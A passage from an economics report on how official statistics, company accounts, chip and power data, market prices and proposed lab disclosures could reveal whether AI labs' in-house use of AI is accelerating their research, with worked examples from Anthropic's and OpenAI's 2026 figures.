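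Even the higher total is small compared with the economy. Consumer surplus rose by $56 billion between the two surveys, or about 0.2% of GDP. But the surplus is large compared with what AI companies earn from chatbots. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, while four leading companies took in roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States.

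The usual objection is that GDP was never meant to measure consumer benefit. It values products at market prices. Syverson points out that people surely enjoyed a large consumer surplus in 2004 as well. Byrne and colleagues compare free online services to a family game of football. GDP includes the ball but not the time the family spends playing, however much they enjoy it. They estimate that free digital services added the equivalent of perhaps 0.3% of GDP a year to well-being, much less than the slowdown in productivity growth.

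Collis accepts the point about GDP, writing in a set of slides that GDP and productivity measure production and "are not meant to measure welfare", so he wants to measure welfare separately. The disagreement is mostly about which measure suits which question. Consumer surplus helps show whether people are better off, but as Byrne and colleagues note, it does not help a government balance its budget.

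This objection does not apply to in-house research. If BEA records a $60 billion discovery at $10 billion, it has mismeasured something that GDP is supposed to count.

### Mobile phones and microchips

Statisticians can also miss progress in products that people pay for. Mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they first went on sale, according to Byrne and colleagues, and by then their price had fallen by about 80%. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that leaving them out made official inflation in telecommunications about 2.3 percentage points a year too high, as Korinek and McKelvey report. If telecommunications made up 2% of consumer spending, the error in overall inflation would have been only about 0.05 points a year, so a statistician looking at total consumption would hardly have noticed mobile phones, even though they were one of the most important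 new products of the period.

A price index can cover a product and still miss most of its improvement, as happened with microprocessors, the main chips in computers. Economists often adjust for quality with a hedonic index, which estimates how much each feature adds to a product's price. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel compared two such indexes for 2000 to 2013, one based on the chips' technical features and the other on scores from tests of how well they performed users' tasks. The index based on performance fell more than 20 percentage points a year faster than the one based on technical features.

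Technical features don't always reflect a better design. For example, a chip may be much more useful because its circuits work together more effectively, even if its clock speed is no higher. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf inferred that official figures might be understating improvements in personal computers by about 4 percentage points a year, since processors made up about 15% of a computer's value.

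The error in chip prices had little direct effect on GDP. Most chips go into other products, so a correction raises the output of chipmakers and the inputs of computer makers by the same amount. Only exports and imports of chips could change GDP, and American trade in semiconductors was roughly balanced.

Microprocessors are therefore a useful precedent for in-house AI. They improved rapidly for more than a decade, official price indexes missed much of the improvement, and the error barely affected GDP. Researchers could find the error because companies sold the chips and anyone could test them. But a model that a lab keeps to itself has no sale price, and outsiders cannot test it unless the lab lets them.

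### What carries over to in-house use

The methods for valuing free services do not work well for in-house AI. BEA already uses the cost method for a lab's research. If a lab also sells the model it uses in-house, statisticians can value that use at the price of the paid version, as OpenAI did for its researchers' use of AI. But this method cannot value unreleased models, and it values the AI service rather than the resulting research.

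Choice experiments need users who can judge what a service is worth to them. A chatbot has millions of such users outside the company that runs it, but an AI agent that works on a lab's research has only the lab's own staff, and most of the benefit goes to the lab's owners. Researchers could ask the lab how much it would have to be paid to switch off its agents for a month, and an answer of $2 billion would imply a value of $24 billion a year. However, a lab raising money would have a reason to exaggerate the figure, and one that wanted to hide its progress would have a reason to understate it.

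Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe benefits almost immediately, whereas a lab's research is an asset whose value depends on what the lab can do with it over several years. Even an honest answer about next month would therefore leave out most of that value.

Syverson's tests would not reveal much about in-house AI either. Few countries have frontier labs, so a comparison of 30 countries would provide little evidence. Comparing GDI with GDP would show nothing, because BEA adds in-house research to both at cost. Syverson was also testing whether mismeasurement could explain $2.7 trillion of missing output, whereas an error of a few billion dollars could hide rapid progress at one lab.

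The evidence on assets is less reassuring than the evidence on free services. Byrne and colleagues found only small effects when they added assets such as training and reorganisation, using estimates of what companies spent on them. The J-curve research used stock-market values instead and found a much larger error. Syverson also contributed to that research, and he repeats in a recent essay (Syverson, 2026) that such errors can reach double-digit percentages and last more than a decade. His views on free services and on assets are compatible because the first concerns benefits to consumers and the second concerns business assets, which include in-house research.

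### Is AI different?

Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasurement did not explain the earlier slowdown, but they expect AI may eventually be different because it can replace human labour. Better chips made workers more productive, and free online services needed people's time and attention. The number of people and the hours in a day therefore limited how much these technologies could add to the economy, and how much statisticians could miss. If AI can do the work by itself, this limit weakens.

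The limit may weaken inside labs before it does elsewhere, since OpenAI's agents already put in more working time than its researchers do.

This argument supports the claim that AI's effects could be large better than the claim that statisticians would miss them. If AI replaced all the accountants at an accounting firm, the firm would still send invoices, and its output would still enter GDP. Statisticians are more likely to miss in-house research because nobody sends an invoice for it. When a lab replaces researchers with AI, BEA may even record less research.

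There are also good reasons to expect the error to be modest again. Research at AI labs is a small part of the economy, and most AI services are intermediate inputs, as microprocessors were. Measured productivity growth has also recovered. Syverson calculates that it has averaged about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s, so there is no longer an obvious shortfall for unrecorded AI output to explain. He is unsure how much of the recovery is due to AI, partly because it began when AI investment was still small. Industries that used more AI tended to contribute more to the recovery, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

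Coyle (2025), in *Measuring AI's economic impact*, is less reassured by the official figures. She points out that steam power and electricity took decades to appear in them, and that even then the measured income gains were surprisingly modest. This is a good reason not to treat a small measured effect as proof of a small real one, but it doesn't show how large the error might be for AI.

The size of the error depends mostly on how quickly the labs' research productivity grows. Byrne and colleagues found that mismeasurement could not explain the slowdown because the error had not grown, but the error from in-house AI could grow within a year. If labs spend $100 billion a year on research, as in the earlier example, a doubling of research productivity would cause only a modest error. A tenfold gain would make measured GDP growth about 1.6 percentage points too low, an error almost as large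 as the slowdown that started the dispute.

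## Which market and physical figures would move first?

Company accounts, asset prices and estimates of chip numbers often come out before official statistics, and outsiders can read them without a lab's help. If in-house AI sped up a lab's research, the lab's spending on research and computing would probably change first, because a lab that gets more out of each chip has a reason to rent more chips before it has anything new to sell. Revenue would follow once customers bought the results. Share prices and interest rates could move at any time, but only if investors knew or guessed what was happening.

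### Revenue, profit and research spending

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. OpenAI had filed on 8 June, according to Rolfes (2026), *Anthropic*, a PitchBook analyst note.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported from investor documents. It reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and $16.8 billion in the third (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so quarterly growth slowed from about 145% to 45%.

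In-house progress raises revenue only after the lab releases something based on it. Before that, it can lower revenue if the lab takes chips away from customers. Mowshowitz gives more ordinary reasons for the slowdown in the third quarter: users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI had an impressive new one, and demand may dip in the summer. An outsider might still have attributed the slowdown to a lab taking chips away from customers.

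Profit is even harder to interpret, because spending more on research lowers it, but research that makes a lab's models cheaper to run raises it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. Either result could occur whether research was fast or slow.

Research spending is more closely linked to in-house use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026. That exceeds its total computing bill of $8.9 billion, so the figure probably covers all research costs, including pay.

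The filing came out almost four months after the period it covers. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, but Mowshowitz thinks the 26 days since that quarter ended were too few to prepare them to the required standard. Once its shares trade publicly, Anthropic will have to report every quarter, normally within 45 days. BEA could then see a jump in Anthropic's research budget in these reports, without waiting for the annual survey.

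Labs also sign contracts for computing years before they use it. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini. These commitments are probably the earliest sign of a build-up in any company's accounts, but they reflect what the lab expects, not what it has achieved. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and a lab with that plan would order chips in advance whether or not the plan was working. A lab that expected many more customers would do the same.

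### How much computing do customers leave over?

If a lab's computing grows faster than its sales require, the lab must be doing something else with the rest. An outsider can estimate the remainder like this:

Computing left over = total computing − (sales × computing cost per dollar of sales) − idle computing

The table applies the formula to Anthropic, assuming for now that no chips are idle. Revenue and total computing expense come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The cost of serving customers comes from Kahn, who reports that it rose 135% in a year.

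| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14-fold |
| Total computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of serving customers | 1.02 | 2.40 | 2.4-fold |
| Computing left over | 1.31 | 6.55 | 5-fold |

Customers took up a smaller share of the lab's chips even though revenue grew much faster than computing. Spending on serving them grew 2.4-fold in a year while total computing grew 3.8-fold, so the share left for other uses rose from 56% to 73%. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, likewise reports that less than a third of the computing bill went to serving customers.

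The amount left over is an upper limit on in-house use because it also includes training runs and experiments that people planned. If agents doing research had used 1% of the remainder in 2025 and 20% in 2026, in-house use would have grown 100-fold, from about $13 million to $1.3 billion. If they had used 10% in both years, it would have grown only fivefold, and the accounts would look the same.

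Even the ceiling depends on knowing what it costs to serve customers. Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar of sales in the first half of 2025, and 15 cents a year later. An analyst who applied the old ratio to the new revenue would have estimated that customers needed $14.3 billion of computing, which is more than the lab's entire computing bill, and concluded that Anthropic had nothing left for research. Its research computing had actually risen fivefold.

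The next table shows how much of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 would be left over under other assumptions.

| Computing cost per dollar of sales | Left over if no chips are idle | Left over if a fifth of computing is idle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 82% | 62% |
| 15 cents | 73% | 53% |
| 30 cents | 45% | 25% |
| 50 cents | 9% | none |

A price cut would mislead the analyst in the opposite direction. If Anthropic halved its prices and customers used its models as much as before, revenue would halve but serving customers would take just as many chips. An analyst who still assumed 15 cents per dollar would put the remainder at 87% instead of 73%, and might mistake the price cut for a surge in research. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to lower its prices.

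Free use creates a similar error. Free users take up computing power but add nothing to sales, so a lab with many of them can seem to do more research than it does. This matters more for OpenAI, because most of its users pay nothing.

Idle chips are also easy to mistake for research, because labs rent computing ahead of demand. Anthropic owes much of its committed spending regardless of how much computing it uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs publish audited figures on how they use their chips, and includes a hypothetical example in which 7% of the computing is idle. That share of Anthropic's computing would have been worth about $600 million over half a year.

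The inference is weaker for the whole industry than for one lab, because most AI computing is probably outside the leading labs. Other companies would be using some of their chips to rank search results or choose advertisements.

A correct figure for research computing still would not show that AI had accelerated the research. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic's researchers also had much more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses this formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

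Software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and labour includes the work of AI agents. If Anthropic's fivefold rise in spending had bought five times as much research computing, progress would have roughly doubled (5^0.45 ≈ 2.1) without any help from agents. But Tadepalli expects labs to buy more computing for researchers who become more productive. In-house AI may therefore cause part of the growth in computing, which makes their effects on progress hard to separate.

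### Chip rents, chip numbers and power

A lab that finds research more valuable should be willing to pay more for chips, so chip rents could rise before any new product appears. Rental prices are also available quickly because cloud companies and brokers quote them continuously. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for renting a rack of advanced chips work out to roughly $10 to $16 per chip per hour, though large labs probably negotiate lower rates.

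Rents also rise when customers want more AI services or when manufacturers cannot make enough chips. A rise would point to research only if sales of AI services were flat, and in 2026 they were growing very quickly. When better chips arrive, rents for older ones fall, which could hide an increase in demand.

The larger problem is that labs rent most of their chips under long contracts, which in Anthropic's case run from one to 20 years. A lab could move 100,000 chips from serving customers to running its own agents without renting any on the open market, and rents might not change. They could rise later if customers the lab could no longer serve went to a rival that then needed more chips.

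Chip numbers cover chips under any contract, so they avoid this problem. Epoch AI estimates them largely from chipmakers' sales, which companies report each quarter. It found that the computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, and their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. These figures don't show how much of that capacity a lab uses for research.

Data-centre power is even easier to observe. Companies need permits for power supplies, and satellite photographs show buildings and cooling equipment months before the chips start running. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a one-gigawatt data centre can power about 500,000 chips. If the owner replaces them with chips that do twice as much work for the same electricity, computing capacity doubles while the power supply stays the same.

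Like investment figures, chip numbers and power would stay the same if a lab moved existing chips from customers to research. They would reveal rapid in-house progress only if the lab responded by building more capacity, which can take a year or more.

### Why physical figures can mislead

Chip numbers leave out improvements in algorithms, which may now matter more than chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he can see training records that outsiders cannot.

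Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks.

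In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates from outside the labs, lowered his estimate of the hardware Anthropic used to train its Claude Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips to possibly 25,000. He also points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all, so the largest may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is small beside the computing that labs now have. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the run takes:

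10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, this costs about $140 million, which is 2% of what Anthropic had left over after serving customers in the first half of 2026. A lab using all 10.7 million H100 equivalents that Korinek and McKelvey estimated for the United States in 2025 would have finished the run in six and a half hours. A project to build a model that advances the frontier can therefore be far too small to notice in national figures for chips or power.

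Physical figures also don't show changes in the speed of progress. Suppose a lab's chips increase 2.6-fold in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so it can do 7.8 times as much. If its agents then help it make algorithms ten times as efficient in a year, the total becomes 26-fold, but an analyst who counts chips would still report 2.6-fold.

Chips still matter because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chip numbers are therefore a better guide to how many experiments a lab can run than to how capable its models are. A lab with few chips would struggle to sustain a rapid acceleration, but having many chips doesn't mean that a lab is accelerating.

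### Pay and hiring

In-house AI could raise or lower researchers' pay and hiring. As long as agents need people to choose projects and check results, each researcher can get more done, so labs have reason to compete harder for researchers. Once agents can do that work too, labs need fewer people. If pay rose and then hiring suddenly stopped, AI progress might have accelerated, but the lab might also have run short of money.

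In June 2025, before OpenAI began using agents heavily, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that early probably reflected competition between companies more than the automation of AI research.

The ratio of computing spending to pay may be more informative than pay alone. If Anthropic's research cost $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including about $6.5 billion for computing, then roughly $3.2 billion went to staff and everything else, a ratio of about two to one. That ratio would rise if a lab replaced researchers with agents, but it would also rise if the lab ran larger experiments.

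Job advertisements appear immediately, although labs may advertise jobs they never fill. Official pay figures by occupation come out only once a year. The closest category, computer and information research scientists, includes people at universities, government laboratories and companies of every kind, so a few thousand researchers at AI labs would barely change its average pay.

### Company valuations

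Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to make, so its share price can rise years before a discovery leads to any sales. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, up from $183 billion in the second half of 2025, according to *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026). A private company's value is known only when someone invests in it or sells a stake, but after a listing its market value changes throughout every trading day.

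GDP excludes such capital gains because they are not production. Counting the rise in Anthropic's value now would also double-count its expected profits, which will enter GDP if and when the company earns them.

Company accounts do include some of these gains, but the rise in Anthropic's value appeared as a profit at Amazon and a loss at Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its stake in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than Anthropic's total revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic recorded a $72.4 billion expense from revaluations, because it had promised some investors notes and other rights that became more valuable as its own value rose. This expense explains most of its reported net loss of $80.7 billion. BEA removes both Amazon's gain and Anthropic's expense.

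In-house progress can change a lab's valuation only if investors find out about it. If they learned of the discovery that another lab would pay $60 billion for, Anthropic's value might rise by about 6%, which is not unusual for a technology company. EconoTimes reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which supply AI computing, fell by more than 30% in October 2026. Investors were comparing the industry's spending with its revenue, so the fall had no clear connection with the pace of research.

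### Long-term interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders would demand a higher rate.

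Economists often write the relationship as:

r = ρ + θg

- r is the real interest rate.
- g is the expected growth of consumption.
- θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.
- ρ measures impatience, including the risk of dying before spending the money.

If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if they come to expect 10% growth, or to 8% if they still expect 2% growth but also a new 5% annual risk of extinction. A ten-year bond's yield reflects expectations for the whole decade. If investors expected 2% growth for five years and 10% for the next five, its real yield would be about 7% today, so bond yields could in principle rise years before growth does.

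The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was close to 2% at the end of 2025, far from that level. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 years. They supported the theory with data from many countries, which showed that higher expected growth tended to go with higher real rates.

Bond yields are available every day, but they respond to many things besides AI progress. The ten-year real yield rose from about −1% in 2021 to about 2.5% in late 2023. ChatGPT was released during that period, but the main cause of the rise was the Federal Reserve raising interest rates to fight inflation. Government borrowing and the demand for money to build data centres also affect yields.

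Critics question several steps in the argument. Investors may be wrong about AI, and someone who bets against them could wait many years to be paid. AI might create products so desirable that an extra dollar stays valuable even to rich people, which would make θ small. If θ were 0.25, expected growth of 10% would give a real rate of only 3.5%. Workers who fear losing their wages to AI might also save more, which would push rates down.

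Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell, including those on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. This is weak evidence about what investors believe, because the sample contains few releases and other news arrived in the same weeks. But it suggests that yields don't reliably jump when AI improves.

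The objection that investors lack information is especially strong for in-house use, because bond traders wouldn't know about progress that a lab keeps secret. Even well-informed traders would respond only to the growth they expected in the whole economy. In the earlier example of a narrow acceleration, efficiency rose tenfold while AI's contribution to GDP growth rose from 0.1 to 0.16 percentage points. With θ equal to 1, that increase would raise the real interest rate by 0.06 percentage points, and the rate often moves at least that much in a day.

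## What could labs and statistical agencies report, and what do those measures show now?

Labs already hold most of the records that outsiders lack, including what job each chip is running, how many researchers they employ, and how much work those researchers hand to agents. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. Five bear most directly on in-house use: how labs divide computing among uses, computing's share of research spending, the number of researchers, researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and gains in computing efficiency.

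### How labs divide their computing

If labs reported how they divide their computing, in-house use should appear as growth in inference for their own staff, especially relative to inference for customers. Suppose a lab's staff use 2 units of computing and its customers use 40. If both double within a year, the lab has simply grown. If staff use instead rises to 20 units while customer use rises to 80, staff use has gone from 5% to 25% of customer use, and the lab has probably changed how it does research.

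Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2026 studies with similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, but found no public data on how much labs spend on inference for research.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports that the share of research computing used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI did not report the final share, which could have been 1% or 50%, for example.

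Over the same six months, agents' token use across the company grew only about 22-fold. The gap may exist because coding for research started from a lower base than other uses, or because newer models need more computing per token. OpenAI cautions that such figures alone do not measure research progress.

Better software can also lower this measure even when agents do the same amount of work. Suppose agents use 10 of a lab's 100 units of computing, and engineers then halve the computing that agents need. The agents now use 5 units out of 95, so their share falls from 10% to about 5%. Labs might also classify the same job differently, with one counting an agent that writes training data as inference and another counting it as part of training, so comparisons between labs would need common definitions.

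### Computing's share of research spending

Chan and colleagues define the capital share of AI research spending as:

Capital share = research computing costs ÷ total research spending × 100

The $10 billion lab from the earlier examples spends $3 billion on staff and $7 billion on computing, so its capital share is 70%. Automation should raise that share, but more expensive chips or larger experiments would also raise it. The table assumes that agents use 5% of the lab's computing in the first year.

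| What happens in the second year | Staff, $ billion | Computing, $ billion | Capital share | Change in staff | Change in chip-hours | Agents' share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replace a third of the staff | 2 | 8 | 80% | −33% | +14% | 17% |
| Chips cost 71% more | 3 | 12 | 80% | none | none | 5% |
| Researchers run larger experiments | 3 | 12 | 80% | none | +71% | 3% |
| Agents replace a third of the staff, and chips cost 40% less | 2 | 4.8 | 71% | −33% | +14% | 17% |

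The capital share reaches 80% in three cases, but agents replaced people in only one of them. Agents replaced just as many people in the last row, but cheaper chips almost completely hid the change. An analyst who also had staff numbers, chip-hours and the agents' share of computing could tell all four cases apart.

Anthropic spends roughly twice as much on research computing as on other research costs, which corresponds to a capital share of about two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI study in which researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which also leaves about two thirds for computing and other costs. But the two figures cover different costs, so their similarity is not evidence that the capital share has stayed the same.

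This would be one of the easiest measures to collect. Companies already calculate research spending for their budgets and taxes, and tax rules supply a common definition.

### Researcher numbers

If a lab kept producing better models while its number of researchers fell, that would suggest automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but those totals include sales, legal and product staff. Chan and colleagues would count only AI researchers, broken down by team and seniority.

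Labs may keep hiring researchers while they automate research, for as long as agents need people to direct them. Headcount might fall only when automation is nearly complete, so a fall would be a late warning.

Chan and colleagues suggest that labs also track how widely researchers' performance varies. If a few researchers learn to direct large numbers of agents, the performance gap between them and the others could widen long before the lab needs fewer people. But a lab would have to judge performance by something like salaries, computing budgets or the number of code changes, and none of these reliably identifies the best research.

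### What researchers say about their own productivity

Labs can ask their staff how much faster AI makes them, how many hours a week it saves, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Some already do. In the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its researchers reported a roughly fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure and a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

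These answers may well be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they mention an influential 2025 study in which AI made engineers less productive. Objective counts are also imperfect measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more research.

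Surveys can also miss real gains. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may stop mentioning a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job. If agents had taken over all routine debugging, a researcher might report only the agents' help with the remaining work.

Even an accurate answer about one task is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, 100 hours of work shrink to 62.5 (50 + 50 ÷ 4), so the researcher is only 1.6 times as fast overall.

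### How fast algorithms improve

Of the five measures, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes closest to measuring what research produces.

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that differ widely, partly because they cover different things:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the first main stage of training), small models | 1.5-fold |
| Pre-training, models of frontier size | 2.5-fold |
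| Pre-training, general estimate | 3-fold |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold |

The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This simple long-run check gives a figure near the middle of the range.

None of these estimates shows that research has accelerated. To show that, a lab would have to report that the yearly gain had risen, say from threefold to sixfold. Outsiders can hardly check this because in 2024 many labs stopped publishing how much computing they used for pre-training.

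Model size also affects measured efficiency. In a comparison cited by Chan and colleagues, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A lab that only increased its training budget could therefore appear to have found better algorithms. Measuring efficiency at several sizes would reveal this, but the lab might have to train extra models it never intended to release.

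Efficiency figures do not show whether people or AI agents found an improvement. In a rare case where a lab did report this, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 with autonomously making several of the gains that made the model cheaper to run. If labs recorded which improvements came from agents, they could report the agents' share of the total gain.

### Time horizons and speed-up estimates

Outside groups can test whether models can do research work, even if they cannot see how labs use the models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks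 with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

That is strong evidence that agents can do substantial pieces of research engineering, but it covers only public models. The tasks also suit AI better than some research does. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent system cards show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

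Labs can build tests from their own work. OpenAI's index of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time. But OpenAI also reported that on one related test, Sol scored 9.7% while Terra, a cheaper model, scored 14.5%. Such uneven results make a single index hard to interpret.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's time horizons to predict when labs will have an "Automated Coder". It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One advantage of this definition is that a lab's managers could say which they would choose.

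In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the group sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. An estimate of a lab's speed-up is more relevant to in-house use than any test score. But analysts have to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from extra computing, and Tadepalli and METR disagree about this in Anthropic's case.

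### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these measures to calibrate their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. Rearranged to fit the available data, it is:

(g_A ÷ g_R) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

- g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.
- g_R is the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experimental compute and inference for research.
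- ε(R,C) is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%.
- ε(C,A) is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so g_A ÷ g_R is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put it on an exponential scale so that each extra point multiplies C by about 2.7. On that scale, ε(C,A) is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

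The loop sustains itself if those 7 points triple research effort again. Effort must rise by about 15% per point for that to happen (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15), compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI's help grew from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

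The 9% estimate is below the 15% threshold, so on these figures the acceleration would not sustain itself. However, modest changes to the assumptions can reverse this result, as the table shows.

| Change to the assumptions | Rise needed per point | Estimated rise per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
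| Efficiency and research effort both grow 10-fold a year | 15% | 9% |
| Staff and agents contribute 55% of research effort, and experiments the rest | 15% | 5% |
| AI's help rose to 1.5-fold over the first 10 points and to 4-fold over the last 6 | 15% | 16% over the last 6 |

The last row is the most worrying, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the return to capability has probably been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and applies to researchers' tasks rather than to research as a whole. The result is therefore weak evidence that labs had not yet reached the threshold, and could soon be out of date.

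Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to estimate ε(R,C), which does not rely on what staff say:

ε(R,C) = γ × S_K

S_K is the share of research spending that goes to inference for research, and γ measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies of the model. Older studies imply γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, inference would have to make up about half of research spending to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even a lab that spent its whole research budget on inference would fall just short.

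If inference made up a tenth of research spending, each point would add only 1.5% to 3%, far less than the 9% implied by the staff survey. Both estimates are flawed, because the lower one uses a value of γ that combines two studies of different tasks and older models, and the higher one relies on subjective answers. Nobody outside the labs can calculate the lower estimate properly, because no lab publishes S_K.

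### What economists want labs to publish

Cunningham and colleagues consider the largest unknowns to be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside labs, how labs divide research spending among its inputs, and how much models contribute directly. They list data that labs could measure and, in their view, feasibly share publicly.

| Data from labs | What economists could estimate with it |
|---|---|
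| Computing used to train models since 2024, including later stages of training | Recent growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms also need more computing |
| Yearly research spending, divided among staff, experiments, inference and data | Growth in research effort |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Which people AI helps or replaces |
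| Trials that randomly give researchers stronger or weaker models | The gain in research from each gain in capability |
| Agents' results on real training problems, and their share of technical advances | AI's direct contribution |
| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both | Whether a shortage of computing would hold research back |

The last item is a cheaper substitute for the ideal experiment, in which a lab would give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress. If managers said that doubling the staff alone would achieve almost nothing, adding agents might not achieve much either.

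Cunningham and colleagues also ask labs to publish a price index for their own research inputs. BEA could use it instead of its general research index, which matches an AI lab's costs poorly. The new index would still not measure how productive each input was.

### An AI satellite account

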